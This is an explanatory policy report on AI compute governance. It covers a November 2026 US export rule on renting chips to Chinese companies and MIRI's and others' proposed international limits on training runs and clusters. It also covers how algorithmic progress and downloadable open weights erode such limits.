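Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department largely closed that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. This applies even if the Chinese company rents through a foreign subsidiary. The rule also covers Macau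 and other countries under American arms embargoes.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s can do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to train a model like SK Telecom's A.X K2, but a run the size of K3's would take about a year or more. By the estimate above, the same chips could run around 7,600 agents. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as one, so a customer could apparently rent smaller blocks from unconnected data centres. Such blocks are poorly suited to training a large model but work well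 for running copies of a finished one.

| What American rules cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | The United States does not allow sales to China |
| Nvidia's H200 | Sellers need an American licence, and buyers need Chinese permission to import; Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November |
| Renting out more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies | Suppliers need a licence; data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
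| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Exporters need a licence, except for many sales to companies with American headquarters |

The department added the five countries in the last row because it thought chips were likely to be diverted from them. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export category for model weights. Ending that category leaves a gap, because a company that obtains a finished model's weights does not need the chips that trained it.

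The new rule has already had effects. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training their models in China and running them overseas. If they do, the rule will slow new models more than it reduces the number of copies. Labs could also train on the restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis believes are already in China.

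### Proposals to forbid large training runs

A country that is ahead could also use its lead to slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects AI much smarter than humans at every mental task to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They therefore propose a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

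The draft agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement and use export controls and sanctions against countries that did not join, with stronger measures if those failed.

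The limit is low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal, as would training A.X K2. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would deprive the world of useful AI and that governments could misuse the monitoring. They also say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

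*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. The table converts chip speeds to H100s, at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training regulated above | Cluster forbidden above | Cluster regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
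| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Both estimates of Mythos's training compute are within the two highest limits, so a licensed developer could have trained it. Miotti's limit on clusters would have been the greater obstacle, because 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. K3's training compute was probably at or slightly above the limit of 10^25 FLOP and at least ten times MIRI's limit.

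MIRI's draft also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, because a developer can start from someone else's weights. DeepSeek's further training of its V3 model into R1 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would have been illegal under the draft. Applied Compute's one-day adaptation of K3 took less than 9 × 10^22 FLOP and would have been just within the limit.

### How long a limit would hold

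*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Training a dangerous model must require a large cluster that governments can monitor, and models trained below the limit must not be dangerous. Barnett sets a much higher bar for "dangerous" than Mythos's skill at hacking. A dangerous model is one that could cause a catastrophe directly or help build another model that could, for example by automating AI research.

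For now, training a leading model takes a large number of chips, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 according to Barnett. Even a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s for 90 days, or 16 H100s for about five years. Governments could locate most of the world's computing power fairly easily, because it sits in a small number of large data centres. An agreement to limit training would also depend on inspectors being able to detect runs that a government or company tries to hide.

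Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for the second condition, because each efficiency gain lets a developer get more capability from a run that is still legal. The table applies the rates discussed earlier to MIRI's limit. The last column shows how quickly the unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one to keep models trained on it from becoming more capable.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Mythos's ability, from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | K3's ability, from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | Unmonitored cluster, from 16 H100s to one |
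|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
| 57-fold | 1.7 years | 7 months | 8 months |

At the tenfold rate, a developer could train a model like K3 within MIRI's limit by the summer of 2027 and one like Mythos by early 2029. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too. Scher and colleagues say that such monitoring might not be possible and would certainly be wrong.

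They conclude that the agreement must also restrict research into better training methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview those researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Barnett thinks some such restrictions are necessary for any pause longer than a few months. But restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

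The draft uses the threefold rate, which is at the low end of current estimates. Scher's own guess for how quickly followers catch up is twentyfold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model like K3 after about nine months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could undermine a limit with little warning.

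Gundlach and colleagues found that the new methods behind the largest gains before 2023 helped much less in small training runs. If this is generally true, a ban on large runs would also deny developers much of the benefit of new methods, and the dates in the table would come later. However, researchers who could not use large runs might focus on methods that work well in small ones.

For hacking, MIRI's limit no longer meets either condition. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks, and use it without doing a training run. To contain it, a government would have to control inference, which takes so few chips that many unmonitored clusters would be large enough. About a dozen H200s can hold K3, for example, and MIRI's draft would let people own that many without monitoring.

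A government cannot reliably eliminate a dangerous model once it has been trained. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A training limit therefore has to be in force before anyone trains the first dangerous model, and nobody yet knows how much compute that will take.
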